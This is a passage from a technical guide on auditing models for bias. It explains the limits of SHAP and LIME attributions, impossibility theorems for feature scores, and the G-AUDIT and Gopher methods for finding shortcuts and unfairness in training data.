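The guide also suggests separating faulty labels from faulty features by retraining the model with sex as an input, purely for diagnosis. In the simulation, the gap that SHAP had attributed to the shopping score moved to sex, while the gap for job history stayed where it was. The guide concludes that the first gap came from the labels and the second from the feature. This works because the simulation's author knows that women and men default equally often. If women really defaulted less often, the training data could be the same, and SHAP would give sex the same scores with no label bias.

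### Explaining errors instead of predictions

Some versions of SHAP use labels because they explain a model's error instead of its output. Their value function is the model's error when only some features are known. A feature gets a negative score if it brings the prediction closer to the label and a positive score if it moves it further away.

For a patient in the second group, the model without last year's cost predicts the average, 8.5. The recorded cost is 7, so the squared error is 2.25. With last year's cost, the model predicts 7 and the error is zero. Last year's cost therefore gets a score of −2.25, which makes it look like a helpful feature. This score is the same in both worlds because the recorded costs are the same.

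Suppose the auditor replaces the recorded cost with the patient's true need. In World A, nothing changes. In World B, the need is 10, so using last year's cost raises the model's squared error from 2.25 to 9, and the feature's score is +6.75. Explaining errors can therefore be very informative once an auditor has a better label, particularly in a model with hundreds of features. But the auditor has to get that label from another source, and comparing it with the model's predictions would directly show that those for the second group are 3 units too low.

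### People and causes missing from the file

Faulty labels are one of several problems that SHAP and LIME can't distinguish from an innocent cause. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses label choice alongside selection bias, unobserved variables and selective labels, which arise when a decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

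Suppose a bank's training file contains 100 rural borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted. These borrowers may be typical of rural applicants, or the rural branch may have lent mainly to people other banks had refused, while only 10 in 100 typical rural applicants would default. If the file is the same in both cases, the model and its score for a rural address are also the same. The bank could find out which is true by lending to a random sample of rural applicants.

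Replacing the training records in SHAP's background data with a representative sample of applicants doesn't reliably solve this. The scores will usually change if the two samples differ in their recorded features, but an auditor who has both samples can compare them directly. If the bank's borrowers are unusual only in ways the records don't capture, changing the background data won't reveal it. A score also doesn't show how many examples it rests on. A rural address could get −0.10 whether the model had seen a dozen rural borrowers or 12,000.

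Unrecorded causes affect the scores of features correlated with them. For example, missed appointments might predict low costs whether patients miss them because they feel well or because no bus runs to the clinic. A model without data on transport would give missed appointments the same score in both cases. Kusner and Loftus use access to healthcare as their example of an unrecorded cause. They recommend stating assumptions about how it affects costs and differs between ethnic groups, then testing how much the conclusions depend on those assumptions.

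### When a strange score prompts a check

A SHAP or LIME attribution can be useful without proving anything about the data, because it can show an expert where to look. LIME's weight on "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier gave the researchers a reason to count that word in the training data. In the health-cost case, SHAP might well have given large scores to past costs, and a doctor might have asked why a tool for finding ill patients relied so heavily on their bills.

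*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two models trained to predict future costs on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients, regardless of the programme's size. Removing suspicious features can therefore reduce the harm even when a better label isn't available.

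But the doctor's suspicion would come from her knowledge of healthcare, and she would be just as suspicious in World A, where the model is fine. She could also ask the developer what the model predicts and learn that it is cost. The experts most likely to see an explanation may not find it strange. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

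Some misleading scores look reasonable. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. She is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will raise her score because of her address, which is correct for predicting arrests. An expert who takes the score as a measure of future crime may find this plausible, although her address should lower a score that measured crime.

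In such a case, leaving out the neighbourhood can improve predictions of crime while making predictions of arrests worse. This is hard to check because the true number of offences is unknown. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony arrests to simulate future crimes under different assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. Leaving it out helped under some assumptions and hurt under others. The data are worth checking whether a score looks odd or plausible.

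### Reading explanations as facts about the data

Many researchers treat attributions as findings about the world rather than as hints. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 63 of them (42 per cent), the researchers used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. Another 15 per cent were worded ambiguously.

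Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated loan decisions, where they knew how each feature affected the outcome. They created 5,000 applicants with ten features each and used a mostly linear formula to decide who got a loan. They trained a neural network to predict these decisions, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. For 100 applicants, they checked whether SHAP and LIME gave each feature the right sign, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones.

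SHAP's signs and rankings were no better than those of random numbers. LIME did better on all three tests, but not well. For one married man whose application succeeded, SHAP gave marriage a negative score, although the formula favours married people. It also gave the largest score to his record of late payments, although credit score has the largest effect in the formula.

Part of this failure follows from what a SHAP score measures. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A higher credit score always helps, but an applicant with a below-average credit score correctly gets a negative SHAP score for it, because it made the loan less likely than an average credit score would have. SHAP would therefore fail the sign test about half the time even if the network had learned the formula perfectly. The result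 is strong evidence against a common way of reading SHAP, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes the model.

Ragodos and colleagues then divided each score by the applicant's distance from the average. This raised the average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one from near 0 to about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining errors are more troubling for anyone who wants to learn about the data, because the obvious correction doesn't remove them.

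The researchers also ran ordinary SHAP and LIME on 100 simulated datasets with between 3 and 100 features. Conditions were close to ideal, with independent features, noise-free labels and models that were 82 to 99 per cent accurate. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got fewer than half of the signs right, and LIME got about half right.

As the network's AUC on the loan data rose from 0.60 to 0.99, the scores from LIME and the adjusted version of SHAP moved closer to the truth, but some signs were still wrong at 0.99. Both methods did worse when features were correlated. When the simulation made married applicants more likely to have a cosigner, they almost never gave marriage the right sign. A network can predict loans accurately while relying on a different mixture of correlated features from the one in the real rule, and a perfect explanation of that network would be wrong about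 the rule.

LIME improved when the researchers used 10,000 samples and a much wider kernel, and when they averaged 100 runs. SHAP and LIME both did better on a network with two hidden units than on an almost equally accurate one with 100. On real home-loan records from Boston, adjusting the scores and choosing a simpler network improved SHAP's signs for ten of 12 features. The researchers judged the signs against an earlier statistical analysis of the same records.

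None of these changes made the scores reliable enough for firm conclusions, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Their simulations also made the task easier in one respect, because the recorded loan decisions were exactly the outcomes the researchers wanted to explain. In World B, even a method that recovered every relationship in the data without error would still describe what patients cost.

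## Three theorems on what a feature score can prove

An exact SHAP score can mislead even an auditor who wants to learn only about the trained model, not the data behind it. Suppose two models use the same two independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no. Model A outputs 1 when the features agree and 0 when they differ. Model B outputs 1 when both are yes, 0.5 when only one is, and 0 when neither is.

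| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output, both yes | 1 | 1 |
| Output, only one yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output, neither | 1 | 0 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP score of each feature at "both yes" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In model A, knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing the other as well raises it to 1. A feature therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.25. In model B, each feature adds 0.25 in either position. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree because the features are independent.

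Suppose the features are a degree and a driving licence, and an employer advances everyone who scores at least 0.4. An applicant who has both would advance under either model. Without the licence, she would advance under model B but not under model A. Her prediction and SHAP scores can't show whether she needed the licence, but running the model once on her record without it would.

### No better than guessing

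Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole class of attribution methods. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the paper in 2024. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output (Lundberg and Lee's "local accuracy").
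- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME lacks the first, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

In a model that uses only income, the other features score zero by linearity, so by completeness income's score is the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. That difference doesn't depend on whether the output rises or falls around the applicant's income. The table shows two invented loan models for five equally common incomes, in thousands of dollars.

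| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An applicant who earns 40 gets an output of 0.5 and a SHAP score of +0.1 from both models. If her income rose to 50, her output would rise to 0.7 in model C and fall to 0.3 in model D.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this method. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, they construct a model that has both. They fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, then adjust its outputs further away until the average gives the chosen score. This requires some background data outside the applicant's neighbourhood and a family of models flexible enough to behave differently in the two regions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

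The theorem applies to two tasks that matter in audits. In recourse, someone wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would raise the output. In spurious-feature detection, an auditor wants to know whether the output reacts at all to small changes in a feature, such as the brightness of a hospital tag. For any rule that the auditor uses to turn scores into answers,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

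Sensitivity is the lowest probability that she correctly reports a reaction, across all models that react to the feature. Specificity is the lowest probability that she correctly reports no reaction, across all models that don't react. If her rule guarantees a sensitivity of 80 per cent, it can't guarantee a specificity above 20 per cent. She could do as well by ignoring the scores and answering "it reacts" at random 80 per cent of the time. These are worst-case guarantees, so the theorem doesn't imply that auditors who use SHAP are wrong half the time.

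To test this in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test cases, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a form of LIME that samples close to the original did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method did well on the images, but the features there were single pixels, which few auditors would ask about.

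The rule used to read the scores in the experiment probably explains part of SHAP's poor result on recourse. Under that rule, a larger positive score was stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But even in a linear model, a helpful feature gets a negative score when its value is below average, as the simulated loans in the last section showed. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its average. This fits the explanation, because no value is below the minimum. The experiment tested only one way of reading the scores for each task, but the theorem covers all of them.

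Direct queries work better because they test the change in question. Suppose a model's output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a feature. An auditor wants to know whether moving the feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries $n$ random values, never accuses a model that doesn't react, and catches one that does with a probability of at least

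$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a probability of 0.92. If the output could change a hundred times as fast, she would need about 575 queries to reach 0.90. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries even when $L$ is 1, so only narrow questions can be answered with few queries. A yes-or-no feature, such as the driving licence, needs only one.

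SHAP's arithmetic is still correct despite the theorem. In models C and D, a score of +0.1 means that the applicant's income puts her 0.1 above the average output, and it does. The theorem also doesn't affect uses of SHAP that involve no inference about small changes to the input, such as Mougan and colleagues' test of whether a person's group can be predicted from the scores.

### What an explanation rules out

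Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set a lower bar in the version of 30 November 2026. They ask whether an explanation excludes anything about a model's other predictions that the explained prediction doesn't already exclude. Someone who receives a prediction for a person $x_0$ starts with a family $\mathcal{F}$ of models that she considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ narrow it down in turn:

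$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

Suppose we draw a random sample of other people. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, a model in the first set can produce at least one pattern of predictions for that sample that no model in the second set can.

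By this standard, the SHAP scores for the degree and the licence are informative. If an auditor knows only that the output for "both yes" is 1, the other three outputs could be anything between 0 and 1. If she also knows that both scores are 0.25, she can work out that the two cases with one yes have the same output, $a$, and that the case with neither has an output of $1 - 2a$. Since no output can be negative, $a$ is at most 0.5, so losing the licence would lower the applicant's output by at least 0.5. But $a$ is 0 in model A and 0.5 in model B, so she still doesn't know whether the applicant would fail without the licence.

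For decision trees of unlimited depth with continuous features, an applicant's marginal SHAP scores don't rule out any pattern of predictions for the other applicants, provided none of them shares an exact value with her. This condition holds if the file records incomes and debts precisely enough. Her scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep tree can therefore put each of the other applicants in a separate tiny box with any output, and its outputs elsewhere can be set to keep the average and her scores the same.

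Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight different outputs. If a sample of applicants already requires all eight, the tree has no spare leaves to adjust, and the scores will generally rule out some patterns. SHAP is therefore informative for shallow trees, but only in the weak sense that it rules out something, which may not be enough to answer an auditor's question.

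Günther and colleagues found the same divide for gradients. Adding a tiny wiggle to the function can change its gradient, or slope, at one point to almost anything without changing the outputs for a sample of other people. Gradients are therefore uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, unless the auditor knows that the slope is bounded and can change only gradually. The paper lists LIME among the variants of gradients, but LIME normally uses outputs from a neighbourhood around the point, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

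For deep trees, adding the SHAP scores of any finite number of applicants to their predictions doesn't let an auditor rule out any more models, so averaging the scores over many people doesn't help. This result is about what an auditor can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely, which is closer to how auditors use them.

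Günther and colleagues' results cover only tabular data, and they leave text and images to future work. The theorem on trees also assumes continuous features. The argument about tiny boxes therefore doesn't carry over directly to the features that matter most in a bias audit, such as sex or a postcode flag, because thousands of applicants share the same value. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend adding information about the model's complexity or its stability near the person concerned.

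### Retrain the model and the ranking changes

Even when SHAP describes one model correctly, a retrained copy may get a different ranking of features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can have all three of these properties when some features are strongly correlated:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
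- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: it decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

For the proof, suppose income and bonus are correlated, and two training runs that differ only in their random choices produce models that rank them in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

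The theorem assumes that retraining can reverse the order, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They classed a dataset as unstable if any pair of correlated features appeared in the less common order in more than 10 per cent of the models. By this measure, 52 of the 77 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features. Their introduction describes this result as a change in the most important feature, but the unstable pair did not have to include that feature.

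Some of these reversals may not matter much. In German credit records, the two features that switched order were the applicant's job and whether the applicant had a telephone. The average score for current account status was about twice that of any other feature, so it probably still ranked first. But reversals can also change the reasons people are given. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models was used for 43.2 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants.

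Strong correlation alone doesn't make features swap places in the ranking. In 32,581 real loan records from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important. In simulated records, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 and swapped places in only 8 per cent of models. Ranking correlated features is a coin flip, as the paper's summary calls it, only when they are also about equally important.

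The main evidence comes from boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model five times and found unstable rankings for 14.5 per cent of neighbouring word pairs, but they ranked the words by attention weights, not by SHAP.

Their remedy, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP scores from about 25 separately trained models and reports a tie when it can't tell two features apart. On the German data, job and telephone no longer changed places. On Taiwanese credit-card records, where the features include bills from consecutive months, one pair still changed places 16 per cent of the time.

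Averaging over models is useful for studying what a training procedure tends to produce, but a single model rejects an applicant, and the average may misdescribe that model. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete SHAP ranking for that model. If the lender retrains every month, the auditor also needs to know whether the ranking will last. Averaging doesn't solve the earlier problems either, since 25 copies of model A would still average 0.25 for each feature.

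### The honours student with a score of zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) tests SHAP against a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses sets of features that guarantee a prediction when we fix them at the person's values and let all other features vary. It keeps only the minimal sets, which no longer guarantee the prediction if we release any one feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

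*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives an invented example in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. For other students, it predicts seven for arts students from a city, four for arts students from elsewhere, and none for humanities or sciences students. The article explains the prediction for an honours student from a city who studies sciences.

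Only her honours status is relevant. As long as it stays the same, the model predicts one activity whatever her subject and background. Without it, the prediction falls to zero. But SHAP scores her honours status at 0, her background at +0.08 and her subject at −0.5.

The score is zero because the effects of learning that she is an honours student cancel out over all the orders. If we know nothing else about her, learning this lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1. If we already know that she studies sciences, it raises the number from 0.5 to 1. Lowering the two predictions for arts students from seven and four to three and two makes honours the highest-ranked feature, although the predictions for honours students and for anyone who studies sciences stay the same.

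The scores are correct as a comparison with the average student, but an auditor could wrongly read a zero as "no influence". If the decisive feature were a protected attribute instead of honours status, this model would pass a check for non-zero scores, even though changing that attribute alone would change the prediction.

Smoother models can have the same fault. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features and a limit on how fast its output can change. At the point being explained, changing the second feature alone never changes the output, yet that feature gets a score of 0.5, while the first, the only relevant one, gets 0. Knowing that a model's output changes gradually may make an explanation informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, but readers still can't safely assume that a higher score means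 a more relevant feature.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes these faults to SHAP's value function, not to Shapley's rule for dividing the total. Létoffé and colleagues keep the rule and replace the value function with a logical one:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the student, every set that includes honours has a value of 1 and every other set has a value of 0. Honours therefore gets a score of 1, and the other two features get 0. In general, a feature now gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

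The repair doesn't help with models A and B. In each model, the output is guaranteed to be 1 only when both features are fixed, so each feature gets 0.5. The new scores show which features matter to the guarantee, but not how far the output would fall without them.

The logical version is also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that, for one class of logical circuits, no corrected definition could have a fast exact algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores. For complex models, it looks for counterexamples only in a sample of records. "Guaranteed" then means that the sample contains none, so a larger sample could change the scores.

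On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP scored an average of 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. On the digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 281. The lack of overlap shows that the choice of value function matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful. With hundreds of pixels to choose from, two methods could also highlight neighbouring pixels in the same stroke and still have no overlap.

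### Rare cases and simple models

One objection to these proofs is that most rely on specially constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer it with a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the background data, any complete and linear score gets the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ wrong in at least a quarter of cases but fewer than half, so it still does better than chance.

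*Explainability is Not a Game* reports results for all non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In more than 99 per cent of them, SHAP gives some irrelevant feature a non-zero score, and in more than 55 per cent it ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Another fault on the article's list occurs in only 1.9 per cent, and the complete reversal in the student example never occurs. These are percentages of functions, not of predictions, so a function can count even if the fault occurs for only one of its 16 possible inputs. Most of these functions also look nothing like a model trained to predict loan defaults. For larger models, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for every even number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a function for which SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero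 score. It does not show that training tends to produce such functions.

Blattner and colleagues got mixed but more encouraging results on credit models, where at least some tools beat choosing features at random. But an auditor can't assume that a good result for one tool on one model will hold for another tool or model.

Real models may also be simple enough for explanations to work. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is why gradients and LIME did better on tabular data than on images, although SHAP mostly stayed close to guessing there. SHAP has its best guarantees for models that add up separate functions of each feature. Jessica Hullman objected, in a blog post about a 2023 talk by Günther's co-author Ulrike von Luxburg, that methods have guarantees in simple settings, where people hardly need an explanation, but lack useful ones for deep networks with many interacting features.

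That objection is slightly too broad, because a complicated network can behave simply around a particular applicant. But to find out whether it does, an auditor has to run the network on altered versions of the applicant's record, and those runs may already show her what a higher income would do.

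## Skin images and income records: auditing the data itself

Running a network on altered records can show how it uses a feature, but an auditor needs the training data to find which examples led it to use the feature that way. G-AUDIT searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. Gopher starts from a trained model's unfair predictions and looks for the training records that contribute most to them.

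### Utility and detectability

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) introduced G-AUDIT and tried it on medical data. Each example in the data has attributes, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, that the model may never receive as inputs. An attribute is a possible shortcut if it helps predict the label and the model could infer it from its inputs.

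Utility measures how much an attribute $A$ tells us about the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures our uncertainty about it, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty left once we know the attribute. Suppose a dataset has 100 skin photographs from each of two clinics. At a clinic for high-risk patients, 60 of the 100 show a malignant lesion, and at a general clinic 20 do. If we don't know the clinic, a photograph has a 40 per cent chance of showing a malignant lesion, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces the entropy to 0.85 bits on average, a drop of about 13 per cent. G-AUDIT rescales utility so that 1 means the attribute determines the label, and corrects for associations that arise by chance.

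A model given only the photograph can't use the clinic unless the clinic can be inferred from the picture. To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a separate network to predict an attribute, such as the clinic, from the picture. It divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one, and predicts the attribute in the part left out. It repeats this until every picture has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

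This can give a misleading result when the attribute and the label are related. The network might predict the high-risk clinic by recognising melanoma, even if the pictures contain no other trace of the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one network on the malignant pictures and another on the benign ones, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

They don't separate the examples by label when the inputs cause the label, as when a patient's condition causes death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, because something else must have killed them. Separating patients by outcome would therefore create a link between wounds and disease even if there was none among patients in general.

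### An artefact that wasn't there

In *Data AUDIT* (2023), Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. They used 7,387 images, planted artefacts in them, and compared the screening results with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models.

For one artefact, the researchers marked some images in the records as having it, more often when the lesion was malignant, but didn't change the images themselves. Networks still predicted the marks much better than chance because they could recognise malignant lesions. After controlling for the diagnosis, the artefact's detectability was indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who skipped this control could easily report the artefact as a shortcut, even though it wasn't in the images for a model to use.

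With the control, the method still found real artefacts. The researchers added random noise to images and weakened it to levels people couldn't see. Networks identified the noisy images perfectly at a strength of 0.05 and with an AUC of 0.71 at 0.01. The detectability measure picked up the noise at both strengths. At 0.001, the networks were close to guessing and the measure was close to zero.

For the main check, Pavlak and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise malignant lesions in images with planted artefacts, then tested each classifier on two sets of images. In one set, the artefact had the same relationship with malignancy as in training. In the other, every benign image had the artefact and no malignant image did, which is the worst case for a classifier that had learned to treat the artefact as a sign of malignancy.

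The screening detected the artefact in 32 of the 36 combinations of artefact and strength of association tested. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which hardly affected the classifiers. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger falls in AUC, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This is good evidence that screening can predict which artefacts will harm classifier performance, although it all comes from artefacts planted in one set of skin images.

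Of the attributes already in HAM10000, image source caused the most concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. Pavlak and colleagues excluded age, sex and the lesion's location on the body from the ranking because doctors consider them relevant to the diagnosis.

### Year, height and width

Drenkow and colleagues later screened ISIC 2019, a collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions. The label was again malignant or benign.

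| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top are unrelated to the patient, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they stand in for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could still detect its original size. An audit confined to legally protected attributes would have left out all three.

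Drenkow and colleagues tested how much a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a classifier's performance. They planted a clearly visible artefact in the images, varied its utility and trained a classifier each time. They then tested each classifier on images in which the artefact's relationship with the label was reversed. At the utility of the top three attributes, the AUC could fall by about 0.2. That is a large loss, but few hospitals would have images in which the relationship is completely reversed, so 0.2 is better read as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

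The zero for skin colour means that the share of malignant lesions hardly varied with recorded skin colour. The dataset may still serve some patients worse than others. Utility is low for any small group, however unusual its labels. For example, if 1 per cent of the images show dark skin, and 80 per cent of those show malignant lesions compared with 40 per cent of the rest, knowing the skin colour removes only about half a per cent of the uncertainty about the label. G-AUDIT also left out images with missing attributes, which may differ from the others.

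The method also works on text. Drenkow and colleagues screened 5,201 excerpts from medical notes, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can be a proxy for both: all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on specialty could still perform differently across these groups. An auditor should therefore check how the top-ranked attributes relate to protected ones, even when the protected ones rank low.

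In 34,386 intensive care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the data, such as a missing temperature. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but a doctor would probably consider it a reasonable sign of severe illness. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful medical sign, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to experts.

G-AUDIT also can't screen an attribute that isn't recorded. If nobody had noted which pictures contain rulers, rulers wouldn't appear in the ranking. A high rank shows only that a model could use the attribute. Rulers, for example, had little average effect on the skin-cancer network that Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested. But an auditor can screen a dataset once for a given task and use the results to plan tests of every model trained on it.

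### How one record moves a fairness gap

Gopher needs a trained model as well as the data. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, designed it to find groups of training records whose removal would make a model fairer. If $F(\theta)$ is the unfairness of a model with parameters $\theta$, such as the difference between men's and women's selection rates, the responsibility of a group of records $S$ is

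$$R(S) = \frac{F(\theta) - F(\theta_{-S})}{F(\theta)}$$

where $\theta_{-S}$ are the parameters after retraining without those records. A responsibility of 0.25 means that removing the group closes a quarter of the gap.

Retraining for every possible group would take too long, so Gopher estimates the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Training looks for parameters that minimize the average loss. At the minimum, the gradients of each record's loss $\ell$ add up to zero. Removing a record takes its gradient out of the sum, so the minimum moves. It moves further if the record's gradient is larger or if the average loss curves more gently around the minimum.

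For a record $z$ among $n$ training records, the estimated change in unfairness after removal is

$$\Delta F \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla F^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes its curvature. $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)/n$ is the estimated shift in the parameters, and $\nabla F$ converts this shift into a change in unfairness.

A toy model predicts high income with a single parameter, $\theta$. It gives every married person a score of $\theta$ and every unmarried person a score of 0. The training file has 100 people, ten of them married, and eight of those ten have high incomes. With half the squared error as the loss, training sets $\theta$ to 0.8. A lender then uses the model on a population in which 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women are married. The average score is 0.48 for men and 0.24 for women, a gap of 0.24.

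An auditor wants to know how the gap would change without one of the eight married people on high incomes. Here $\nabla F$ is 0.3, $H$ is 0.1 and $\nabla\ell(z)$ is −0.2, so the formula gives a change of 0.3 × 10 × (−0.2) / 100 = −0.006. This is quite close to the result of retraining, which would set $\theta$ to 7/9 and reduce the gap by 0.0067.

It is much worse for a group. If we remove five of the eight, the simple method adds up five separate estimates, as if each record were the only one to go. But every removal leaves fewer married people in the file, so the next one has more effect. A second-order estimate includes a correction for this:

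$$\Delta F \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla F^{\top} H^{-1} g_S + \frac{1}{n^2}\nabla F^{\top} H^{-1} K_S H^{-1} g_S$$

$g_S$ is the sum of the gradients in the group, and $K_S$ is the sum of the second-derivative matrices. This form is simplified, and Gopher weights the terms slightly differently.

| Married people on high incomes removed | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Change after retraining |
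|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0060 | −0.0066 | −0.0067 |
| 5 | −0.030 | −0.045 | −0.060 |

For the group of five, the first-order estimate is half the true change and the second-order estimate is three quarters of it. Pradhan and colleagues found the same pattern in credit records, where second-order estimates were generally closer to the results of retraining and all the estimates got worse for large groups.

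### Searching for groups with a description

A list of 50 row numbers wouldn't help an auditor much, so Gopher considers only groups that it can describe with a few conditions, such as "female and aged 45 or over". The search has four steps:

1. List every single condition that covers at least a minimum share of the records, usually 5 per cent.
2. Combine pairs of patterns that differ in only one condition.
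3. Keep a combination if it still covers enough records and its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both patterns it came from.
4. Rank the patterns by responsibility divided by the share of records they cover, and skip any that largely overlap with a higher-ranked one.

The third step removes many patterns that are longer but no more informative. Even so, when Pradhan and colleagues searched 1,000 German credit records and allowed up to six conditions, the search produced 62,955 candidates and took about 25 minutes. With up to four conditions, it took 18 seconds.

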